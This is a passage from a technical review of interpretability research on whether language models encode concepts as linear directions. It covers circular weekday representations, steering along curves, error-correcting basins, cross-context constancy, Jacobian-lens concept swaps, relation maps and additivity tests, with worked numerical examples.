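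In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering the same Llama model towards care, fairness and sanctity gave nearly straight dose-response curves, with R² (the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for) above 0.97. But a high R² hardly distinguishes a straight line from an S-curve. A straight line fitted to an exact S-curve has an R² of 0.995 between probabilities of 12% and 88%, and 0.97 between 2% and 98%. Comparing the slope at the start with the slope further out would distinguish them better.

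### Weekdays, ages and bell curves

Concepts with a cyclic order give the clearest examples of curvature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In both models, days of the week and months of the year lay on circles in calendar order.

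Two coordinates could represent two unrelated concepts, as latitude and longitude might, rather than one two-dimensional concept. To test for this, Engels and colleagues rotated the plane through every angle and measured the mutual information between the coordinates (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). It would fall to zero at some angle if the concepts were unrelated, but for the weekdays it never fell below 0.95 bits. A second test looked for groups that only combine concepts that never occur together, and the calendar groups in GPT-2 again scored among the least reducible. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use them in calculations, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

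If the seven days are equally spaced on a perfect circle, each step from one day to the next points 51 degrees away from the previous step. The Monday-to-Tuesday and Thursday-to-Friday steps point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90. The seven steps add up to zero, so the mean difference for "one day later" is the zero vector. A linear readout can still identify Tuesday perfectly, because a straight line can separate its point from the other six. The same is true of every other day, so each has its own direction, but representing the weekday as a whole takes a two-dimensional plane.

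The encoding of a cyclic concept, such as the day of the week, has to curve, but the encoding of a person's age need not. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of concept in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer, then drew a smooth curve through these averages and another through the corresponding output probabilities.

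The first two columns of numbers below give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The last two give the deviation from the model's natural outputs, accumulated over 50 steps of steering from one answer to another.

| Concept | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, distance along curve | Deviation, straight steering | Deviation, steering along curve |
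|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Straight steering made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint of some paths unrelated words were more likely than any single answer. If the averages for Monday to Thursday lay in order on a line, steering straight from Monday to Thursday would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Ages are the most informative case, because they could have lain on a line and clearly did not.

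The steering comparison gives the curve some advantage, because the curve runs through the averages of the intermediate answers and the straight path is built without them. In a second experiment, which is less open to this objection, Wurgaft and colleagues took a path through the natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the match was only partial. They limited the search, however, to 32 dimensions chosen from the activations themselves.

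When the encoding is curved, steering in a straight line can also change a property it was meant to preserve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curved path. Steering in a straight line from the activations for 300 towards those for 700 moved the mean to 500 but made the output distribution much wider. Steering along the curved path kept the standard deviation close to 100.

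This widening is not mathematically necessary. If the scores for the possible numbers followed the two bell curves exactly, averaging the scores for 300 and 700 would give a bell curve of the same width centred on 500. The model therefore lacked a straight encoding of the mean even though one was possible.

Probes gave a similar result. Nine linear probes, one for each mean, together identified the right mean with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a first-layer probe trained only to tell 300 from 350 got worse at telling neighbouring means apart the further they were from those values. So the mean can be linearly readable at every point even when there is no single direction for "larger mean". These experiments used numbers and a small model, and the results may not apply to concepts such as sentiment. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in two other small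 models, its curved steering method works best on behaviours whose activations lie on strongly curved surfaces. If so, straight steering may be good enough for many other behaviours.

### Error-correcting basins

A direction can also fail the range test while pointing the right way throughout, because the network responds in steps. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around circles centred on the origin, which changes their direction but not their length, and measured how fast the activation a few layers later changed in response. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, it changed slowly around natural activations and quickly between them.

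Later layers squeeze together the activations inside each slow region, called a basin, which removes small errors, and they stretch the space between basins. Synthetic activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin. The height of the barrier between two activations separated natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On this account, steering moves an activation from one basin into another. When the researchers pushed a single token's activation into the refusal basin, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to explain why the sky is blue.

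This is bad news for tests based on infinitesimal derivatives. Suppose that a coordinate in a later layer follows the curve

s(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−12(m − ½))),

and that the log-odds of the concept are proportional to s. The slope at m = 0 is 0.03, which predicts a change of 0.03 for a full step from m = 0 to m = 1. The actual change is 0.995, more than thirty times as large. A derivative taken at a natural activation measures the network where it responds least, so it can make an effective vector look useless, or rank two vectors in the wrong order. A test has to take steps as long as the differences between real activations.

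In this example, the response is an increasing function g(w·h) with a sharp bend in g, so the first-order prediction fails even though moving along the direction still increases the response. Recording both the distance at which the response departs from the straight line and the distance at which it stops rising is therefore useful. An early departure from the line refutes the claim that equal steps have equal effects, but the direction still works until the response stops rising.

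Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the distance between basins matters in practice. They steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, using either one tuned strength for all tokens or a separate strength for each activation that placed it at the bottom of the next basin. On Wikipedia text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 68.1% of the time with the fixed strength and 69.1% with the separate strengths. On other web text, the figures were 74.8% and 77.9%. The distance to the next basin varies, but a fixed step usually works well enough, which supports using one direction for this concept.

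Derivatives also don't capture differences between directions that appear only at larger steps. For an infinitesimal push v, the size of the response in a later layer is ‖Jv‖, where J is the Jacobian. In the plane of any two directions, the pushes that produce equal responses form an ellipse, which has no corners or bulges that would single out particular concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for such bulges by pushing activations far enough for the response to cross a threshold. They pushed along mean-difference directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of two of these directions.

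Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted each boundary with an exponent p, where p = 2 is an ellipse and larger values mean that mixtures need a stronger push than pure directions. Over 318 pairs of concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, the median was 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions. Five other models also gave values above 2 for concept directions. One would expect this if later layers preserve concepts and suppress noise. The effect is small, though. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% stronger than either direction alone. The researchers also allow that layers may just return activations to a curved surface, without any concept having a fixed direction. In preliminary searches, they found some directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like concepts.

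### Counterexamples, or linear in more dimensions?

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), but changed the title after a debate about what "linear" means. They now describe the circles as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

The two readings agree on the data but concern different claims. The weekday circle shows that not every concept has one constant shift, but h could still be a sum with one term per concept.

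The second reading still has to rule out some encodings. In the Anthropic note, Olah requires a concept's vector to lengthen as the concept intensifies, so a change of meaning can only turn the vector. The calendar circles fit this requirement, since the main component of each group reflects intensity and the overall shape resembles a cone. Olah also suggests checking for continuity, for example whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues report that the weekday circle in Mistral 7B does follow continuous time.

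The best way to separate the readings is to track how many dimensions the concept needs as researchers sample more of its values. The averages for the seven days of the week always fit into six dimensions, so saying that they lie in a subspace is informative only because two dimensions are enough. The 64-dimensional space in which Wurgaft and colleagues drew their curves could hold any arrangement of seven days, twelve months or 26 letters. If the number of dimensions levels off as researchers add values, a linear claim of that dimension survives, but if it keeps growing, the subspace describes only the values already sampled.

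Holding out some values makes the test stricter. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, one rotation matrix maps each day to the next. A researcher could estimate this matrix from five days, use it to predict the other two, and then apply it to the model's activations. "One day later" would then be a linear map that works for all seven days, although it is not a constant shift.

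### Dividing the space into regions

Another response to curvature is to give each part of activation space its own directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions. Each region k has a centre μ and a matrix W of ten local directions, so that an activation inside it is approximately

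h ≈ μ + Wz,

where z gives its position within the region. One region covered films, for instance, and its local directions separated genres. A broader concept such as emotion spread over several neighbouring regions.

To steer, they moved h part of the way towards a region's centre μ, replacing it with (1 − α)h + αμ. The shift is α(μ − h), which depends on where h starts, so there is no common steering direction. In most settings this worked better than steering with sparse autoencoder features, typically scoring about twice as high on a combination of coherence and fit to the concept.

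This method is linear within each region but not across regions. Shafran and colleagues can write the whole reconstruction as one matrix multiplied by a list of coefficients, but the coefficients include the probability that h belongs to each region, which is not a linear function of h. The matrix form is therefore not evidence of global linearity, and neither was Golden's exact map for a single text. The family of probes in the bell-curve experiment, which Sarfati and colleagues describe as a linear representation of a "field", is not evidence of global linearity either, because the choice of probe changes with the mean even though each probe is linear.

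With enough regions, straight pieces can fit any smooth curve as closely as required. If n equal straight pieces replace a unit circle, the largest gap between a piece and its arc is 1 − cos(π/n), which is 0.076 for 8 pieces, 0.019 for 16 and 0.005 for 32. Doubling the number of pieces cuts the error to about a quarter, as Taylor's theorem predicts for any smooth curve. A claim that the encoding is linear within regions is the original global claim if there is only one region, and it is trivially true if each text has its own. Such a claim can fail only if it fixes the number of regions, their dimension and the permitted error on new texts.

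The regions follow whatever separates activations most, so their number still doesn't directly measure how curved a concept is. As Shafran and colleagues increased the number, more of Gemma's regions formed around single words or other narrow patterns, while most of Llama's remained broad topics even at 32,000. Measuring one concept's curvature this way would require counting only the regions that its own texts occupy and checking how much the concept's direction changes from one region to the next.

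## Whether one direction serves across inputs and contexts

If a concept c varies smoothly, every activation has a direction that raises it, but these directions have to be similar only at nearby activations. If M bounds the curvature of c, the gradients at h and h′ can differ by as much as M‖h − h′‖, which is almost no constraint when the activations of two texts are far apart. So if a vector estimated on film reviews also makes emails and news reports more positive, smoothness can't be the reason. Constancy across inputs is therefore the most direct test of a linear claim. The range test can't replace it, because it covers only one line from one activation. For instance, the context flip c = h₁·h₂ passes the range test at any distance but fails the test of constancy across inputs.

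A context, for this purpose, is everything about a text except the concept, such as its topic, its wording or the task it sets.

### Measuring agreement between contexts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work with a very small case in which a network is shown squares and circles in red or blue. The concept is shape and the context is colour. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives one shift, u_red, and the same subtraction for blue gives another, u_blue. The cosine between the two is the parallelism score, which neuroscientists also use on brain recordings. A score of 1 means the shifts point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means the context reverses the concept, as seems to happen to some truth directions during a conversation.

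To see what lowers the score, let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, let k be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and write each average as

a + s·p + k·q + s·k·e.

Any four averages fit this form. The vector e is an interaction term, the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour. The shifts are then u_red = 2(p + e) and u_blue = 2(p − e). If p and e are at right angles, the score is

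(‖p‖² − ‖e‖²) / (‖p‖² + ‖e‖²).

An interaction half as long as p gives a score of 0.6, and one as long as p gives 0.

One can also measure cross-condition generalisation by training a probe on red pictures only and testing it on blue ones. Yang and colleagues show that if the probe points along u_red and the blue scores are roughly normally distributed, its error rate on blue pictures is about Φ(−D·α). Here α is the parallelism score, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and D is half the distance between the two blue averages divided by the spread of the blue scores.

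| Parallelism score | Error on blue, D = 2 | Error on blue, D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 99.4% |

When the classes are far apart, a probe can transfer to a new context with almost no error even though the shifts in the two contexts are 60 degrees apart. Good transfer is therefore evidence that the same readout works in both contexts, but only weak evidence that the shift is constant.

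A probe can also transfer badly even though its direction still works in the new context. The formula assumes that the threshold sits midway between the two blue averages. If colour moves every activation along the probe's direction, the old threshold may put all the blue pictures on one side. A fair test of the direction either refits the constant b in the new context or uses a measure such as AUROC, which needs no threshold.

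Both measurements concern where activations lie. To compare effects on the output, researchers find the direction that works best in one context, use it in another, and divide its effect there by the effect of the second context's own best direction.

Measures of how well a concept's directions agree across contexts need two baselines. The first is the cosine similarity between random directions, which in high dimensions is so close to zero that even 0.1 is unlikely to arise by chance. But agreement of that size might come from something all steering directions share, such as a component to which later layers are very sensitive. The second baseline, the similarity between directions for different concepts across the same contexts, shows how much of the agreement comes from what they share.

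There is also a ceiling on the measured cosine, because shifts estimated from a limited number of texts contain noise. If the noise in each estimate is as long as the true shift, two perfectly parallel shifts will have a measured cosine of only about 0.5. Splitting the texts from one context in half and comparing the two estimates shows how high the cosine could have been.

Real networks seldom reach a score of 1, although some theories, including that of Jiang and colleagues, predict that they will with training. Yang and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, and its score did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1. In their simplified linear model, the final score is 1 if either the inputs or the training targets lack the interaction term, and below 1 otherwise. They also prove that the score is lower just after two common non-linear functions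 than just before them. Removing non-linearities improved both the score and the transfer of probes in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3. Anyone who claims that a direction is constant therefore has to specify where in a layer the claim applies.

### Locally best directions in language models

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested constancy in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the results were discouraging. They chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 openings like "The main takeaway is" in ways that expressed each concept, and also in neutral ways. They used the tokens that occurred only in the completions expressing a concept to represent that concept. They measured the concept's strength in the output as P, the total probability the model gives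 to those tokens.

Suppose someone adds a small vector v to the activation. With J the Jacobian from the activation to the scores of all tokens, Jv lists how much each token's score changes. Let r be 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others. To first order,

change in P ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The formula only rewrites the derivative. Softmax turns a change in scores into a covariance between r and Jv, and a covariance is two standard deviations times a correlation.

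Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity, meaning how much the push changes the output in any way. They found that only a few directions have much of it. The median effective number of these directions was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions, and the directions varied with the context. Mean-difference vectors had 26% more capacity than probes and 90% more than random directions.

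The second factor, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%. As long as the steered text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Steering along random directions had the same result, so the limit on which tokens gain probability comes mostly from the context.

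Alignment, the correlation that measures whether the tokens a direction promotes belong to the concept, bears most directly on constancy. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction with the best alignment at each activation, using eight neutral contexts per concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles. In later layers, they were more similar to one another than to the best directions for different concepts, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When a direction from one context was used in another, it kept less than 10% of the best alignment possible there in early layers and at most about 40% in later layers.

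Another experiment used one fixed direction per concept, the mean difference, in 16,000 passages of web text. The effect was 84% smaller in the bottom quarter of cases for capacity than in the top quarter, and 95% smaller for responsiveness. For alignment, the effect reversed in the bottom quarter, where the vector made its own concept less likely.

The effect of adding a vector also depends on its position in the text. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a vector for green was added at different tokens. The last token had the highest capacity, but the vector's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the vector at "green", seven positions earlier, had 3.2 times the first-order effect on the final prediction of adding it at the last token.

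### Best nowhere, useful everywhere

The cosines below 0.2 do not rule out one direction per concept, because a single direction can work in every context without being the best one in any.

Suppose the best direction in context i is g_i = w + n_i, where w is the same in all contexts and each n_i is specific to its context and orthogonal to w and to the other n_i. If each n_i is twice as long as w, the cosine between the best directions of any two contexts is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If g_i is the gradient, a unit step along it has the largest possible effect in context i. A unit step along another context's best direction has 20% of that effect, because the part specific to the other context does nothing in context i. A unit step along w has 1/√5, or 45%, of the largest effect in every context. More generally, if the cosine between contexts is ρ, the shared direction keeps √ρ of the best effect.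 Averaging the best directions from some contexts and trying the average in others would be a fairer test than trying one context's direction in another.

The measured directions also differ between contexts where the encoding is flat. Even in the last layer, where token scores are linear by construction, the direction that best promotes a *group* of tokens depends on the context, because the formula weights tokens by their current probability. The best direction for promoting trust might favour "reliable" after one opening and "faith" after another. The low cosines therefore rule out a single optimal direction for promoting these words, but not a constant shift.

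The loss from low responsiveness comes from measuring the effect in probability, so it is not evidence against constancy either. When the effect is measured in log-odds, the factor √(P(1 − P)) no longer shrinks it.

The reversals are harder to reconcile with a shared direction. Such a direction doesn't have to be the best one in every context, but it must raise the concept, and in some contexts the mean difference lowered it. The researchers selected those cases for their low alignment, so the result shows that such contexts exist but not how common they are.

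Shafran and Geva's remedy depends on different contexts sharing some influential directions. They averaged the matrix that measures capacity over many texts and confined each probe to the 128 directions with the largest average capacity. The restricted probes steered 17% better than ordinary ones in Llama, 23% better in Mistral, 57% better in Qwen and 118% better in Gemma, while median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. If each context had entirely different influential directions, the average would have favoured no particular subspace and the restriction should have helped very little. Mean-difference vectors often steered about as well without the restriction.

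### Fixed orientation, varying strength

Context could also have a milder effect, changing how far the activation moves along a concept's direction but not the direction itself. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) propose something close to this in *Invariant Atoms*. They rewrote texts, sometimes preserving the meaning and sometimes changing it, and recorded how the activation moved each time. They then trained a set of shared directions to reconstruct the movements caused by changes in meaning, using only a few directions for each, while responding as little as possible to changes in wording.

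For a text x, the directions are

A(x) = A₀D(x),

where A₀ holds the shared directions and D(x) is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each by a number between 0 and 2. The context can therefore switch a direction off or double it, but it can't turn or reverse it. Ahtesham and Zhong report that the directions come out similarly when training is repeated, affect the model's predictions and carry over to new texts and new kinds of paraphrase.

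This is evidence that a description without rotation works reasonably well. It can't show that the network doesn't rotate its directions, because the method can't represent a rotation. A version that allowed rotation might predict new texts better, and comparing the two would settle the matter. The method also chooses the directions that make up each change separately, so the same concept could use one set of directions in a legal text and another in a recipe, with both sets drawn from the same dictionary. A claim of constancy requires a named concept to use the same directions in both texts.

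### Averaging over a thousand prompts

If a concept's direction has one component shared across contexts and others specific to each context, averaging over contexts should recover the shared component. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they computed the Jacobian from the activation at one position to the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones, then averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts. Combining the averaged matrix with the final layer's token vectors gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "France" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "France" now or later.

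An average of derivatives could easily be useless for large changes in a particular text. A concept swap tested this by exchanging the amounts of the "France" and "China" directions in an activation and leaving the rest unchanged. In this example, the same swap made the model answer for China whether the prompt asked for France's capital, language or continent.

Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps made the model's top choice the right answer for the new concept. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Country swaps worked best, while number-word swaps worked badly. Failures were concentrated in cases where the activation contained little of the original concept's direction before the swap.

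The swaps also worked on concepts that never appear in the text. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each swap takes a large step in a particular context, along directions estimated from other texts, so local linearity does not explain the results.

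The shared part of a concept seems to be small. Gurnee and colleagues estimated concept vectors separately and split each into a part that 16 of the averaged directions could reconstruct and a remainder, which held about 93% of the variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping along the reconstructed part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

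Whether the direction works also depends on the task. When a passage was in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish. The direction works for questions about the language of the text, but the model apparently doesn't rely on it to write in that language.

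Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain which directions survive the averaging. They define the context coherence of a direction v as

‖average of G_c·v‖ / average of ‖G_c·v‖,

where G_c is the Jacobian in context c, averaged over later positions. The ratio is 1 if v produces the same response everywhere. If it produces equally long responses at right angles in n contexts, the ratio is 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,000 prompts. The average keeps a direction in proportion to this coherence, to the size of its effect and to how steady the effect is over later tokens.

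Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that tracked hidden states in artificial sequences. In one task, a separate "key" reversed the displayed value of a state. When the key reversed it half the time, the coherence in the mathematically ideal solution was zero, just as the average gradient of c = h₁·h₂ is zero. The trained transformers' coherence was much higher than zero for that state, but lower than the ideal for states that the key rarely or never reversed. They suggest that transformers may be biased towards context-independent processing, though their evidence comes only from toy models.

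The theory implies that we can't use the Jacobian lens to measure what share of concepts have a constant direction, because it filters out those that don't. The averaged matrix also doesn't have to resemble any single Jacobian. In four open models, its singular values differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians. A better test of constancy would be to compute context coherence for a given steering vector and compare it with the value for random vectors.

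### One linear map for a whole relation

Averaging derivatives in this way began with research on factual relations. In 2000 Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing a relation, such as "plays the instrument", as a matrix that turns a subject's vector into the matching object's vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues asked whether language models do something similar without being designed to, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023).

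Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation at the end of the name in some middle layer, and F(s) the late vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers computed the Jacobian J_i of F at eight subjects s_i and averaged, to get

F(s) ≈ βWs + b, where W = average of J_i and b = average of F(s_i) − J_i·s_i.

With a single subject and β = 1, this is the first-order Taylor approximation, which must be accurate close to that subject but need not be for other musicians. If it is accurate for them too, the direction in s that raises the score of "trumpet" is the same for all of them. Trying the approximation on other musicians therefore tests whether the gradient is constant for every possible answer at once.

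The derivative points in roughly the right direction but underestimates the size of the change, and the factor β corrects for this. Hernandez and colleagues used β = 2.25 for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Flat basins around natural activations, like those Finlayson and colleagues describe, would produce such an underestimate.

They tested the map on new subjects and measured its faithfulness, the rate at which its top token matched the model's. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map's top token matched the model's on a majority of subjects. Adding a constant shift to s did worse, as did a regression trained on the same eight examples. The map also did badly when applied to the subject's initial word vector, so the subject's name alone doesn't explain the map's success.

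The linear methods failed on some relations. None reached more than 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. A differentiable network can therefore produce correct answers and still fail this test, which is necessary if the test is to distinguish linear encoding from mere differentiability.

Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to find a change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". Across relations, the success of such edits correlated with faithfulness at 0.84 when they chose the layer and other settings to suit the edits, and less strongly when they chose the settings for faithfulness.

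### Which relations pass

The contrast between relations persists in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team chose the layer and β on the same subjects that it scored.

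A map's success on a relation counts for less when a few answers or first tokens cover most subjects. A first name has only two likely genders, and for 54 of 91 people the first token of the model's answer to "which university?" was "University". A map can do well on such relations while ignoring most of what distinguishes one subject from another. Relations such as father and chief executive have hundreds of possible answers, so each success on them would count for more.

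Rohweder and colleagues looked for the cause in the subject instead of the relation. They averaged Jacobians over entities of the same type in the prompt "{} is known for", which mentions no relation, and checked how highly the result ranked the answer that the model would later give. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, and at 0.78 after they controlled for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer tokens. A relation tends to pass if its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation before the prompt mentions the relation.

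Much of this seems to depend on training data. Lee and colleagues list only one empirical study of when linear representations appear, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025). For 25 factual relations, the researchers counted how often each subject and object had occurred together in the OLMo models' public training data by various points in training. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with the success of edits made with that relation's map, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the object's.

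Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation's pairs had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Relations above the threshold tended to have good maps even at an early checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens of training, but some relations below it had them too. The study is correlational, and the maps also improved with the model's accuracy at recalling the facts, so frequency may matter partly because it helps the model learn them. Still, smoothness can't account for the pattern, because the network is equally differentiable before and after a relation's pairs reach the threshold.

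A map that works for every subject will also produce answers for subjects that don't exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models about invented people, places and companies, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The right response was to decline, but a model asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in might answer "United States". Models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that the shared map produces a plausible answer whether or not the model knows anything about the subject. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not intervene on the map.

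Lu and colleagues fitted each map by regression and measured linearity by how much closer in angle the map brought the subject's vector to the object's. The relation between stars and their constellations scored 0.92, although Hernandez and colleagues' maps recovered fewer than 30% of constellations. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but this measure is also more lenient than faithfulness, because a map that returned the average constellation vector for every star could score well. Such a map would also produce a constellation for any invented star, which would explain the hallucinations without a direction for each answer. Lu and colleagues controlled for how concentrated each relation's answers are and still found a link between linearity and hallucination, but they say these controls don't fully separate the two explanations.

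## Whether combined concepts add up

The context in a constancy test is often another concept. Suppose the contexts for sentiment are English and French. If a review's activation shifts in the same way from negative to positive in both languages, then sentiment and language are additive: changing both at once moves the activation by the sum of the two separate shifts. The interaction term measures any departure from this. Let f(x, y) be the average activation of reviews, where x is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and y is 1 for French and 0 for English. The interaction is

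I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, negative English reviews are at (0, 0), positive English at (4, 0), negative French at (0, 3) and positive French at (4, 4). Starting from negative English, changing sentiment alone moves the activation by (4, 0), and changing language alone moves it by (0, 3). These main effects sum to (4, 3), but positive French reviews are at (4, 4), so the interaction is (0, 1). Its length is 1, about 18% of the length of the joint shift. No agreed threshold separates a small interaction from a large one, so anyone claiming additivity should state how large a share they tolerate.

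When an encoding is smooth, small changes combine almost additively. If sentiment and language could vary continuously, the smooth encoding f(x, y) = (4x, 3y + xy) would pass through all four points. Raising both x and y from 0 to 0.1 instead of to 1 shrinks the main effects tenfold, to 0.4 and 0.3, but shrinks the interaction a hundredfold, to 0.01. In general, small steps of δ and ε produce an interaction of about δε times the mixed second derivative of f. Two tiny steering vectors will therefore have nearly additive effects on any smooth output, whatever they represent, so a test of additivity needs changes as large as the differences between real texts.

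### From two concepts to many

Setting I to zero and rearranging gives

f(1,1) − f(0,1) = f(1,0) − f(0,0).

The left side is the sentiment shift in French, and the right side is the sentiment shift in English. So for a binary concept and a binary context, the interaction is zero exactly when the shift is the same in both contexts. The shifts must match in length as well as direction. In the example, the language shift is (0, 3) for negative reviews and (0, 4) for positive ones, so its parallelism score is a perfect 1 even though the interaction is not zero.

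Additivity across many concepts requires more than a constant shift for one of them. An activation could be x·v + g(u), where x is the sentiment, v is a constant shift, and u is everything else in the text. Full additivity requires g to be a sum of separate shifts too. With two yes-or-no concepts, a starting activation and two shifts predict four activations, but three of those are needed to estimate the start and the shifts, so only the fourth can test additivity. With ten concepts, one starting activation and ten shifts would have to predict the activations for all 1,024 combinations. Testing concepts in pairs isn't enough, because if a component appears only when three particular concepts occur together, any two of them add perfectly when the third is absent.

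Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a reason to expect this structure in some networks. They require linear readouts trained on a limited set of combinations to classify every combination correctly, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on. For binary concepts and standard training, they prove that the representation must then be a sum, with the shifts for different concepts at right angles. The requirement of identical probabilities is very strong, and they call it an idealisation.

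Real image models only partly represent combined concepts as sums of concept vectors. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, these sums accounted for 40% to 60% of the variance relevant to the concepts, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with a better additive fit also classified unseen combinations more accurately, so the additive part seems to matter.

### Predicting combinations left out of the fit

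A word analogy is the smallest test of this kind. If royalty and gender add up, the vector for "queen" should equal king − man + woman, and any error is exactly the interaction between the two concepts. Analogy benchmarks don't report this error. They count a success if the right word has the highest cosine similarity to the predicted vector, so the score also depends on which other words are nearby. Standard scoring excludes the three words in the question, which raises the score because the nearest word is often one of them.

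GloVe scores 75% on one such benchmark but below 30% on the larger BATS. Lee and colleagues conclude from this drop that linear structure depends on the dataset and the linguistic features it covers. A few famous analogies are therefore poor evidence that word vectors are additive in general.

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test on whole sentences. They used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, labelled with 90 combinations of 47 labels. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels location, theatre name and genre. They averaged the sentence vectors for each combination, fitted one vector per label to 89 of the averages, and predicted the remaining average as the sum of its label vectors. They did this for every combination, then repeated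 the test with the labels shuffled 100 times.

| Sentence vectors | Cosine with true average | Same, shuffled labels | True average among five nearest | Same, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
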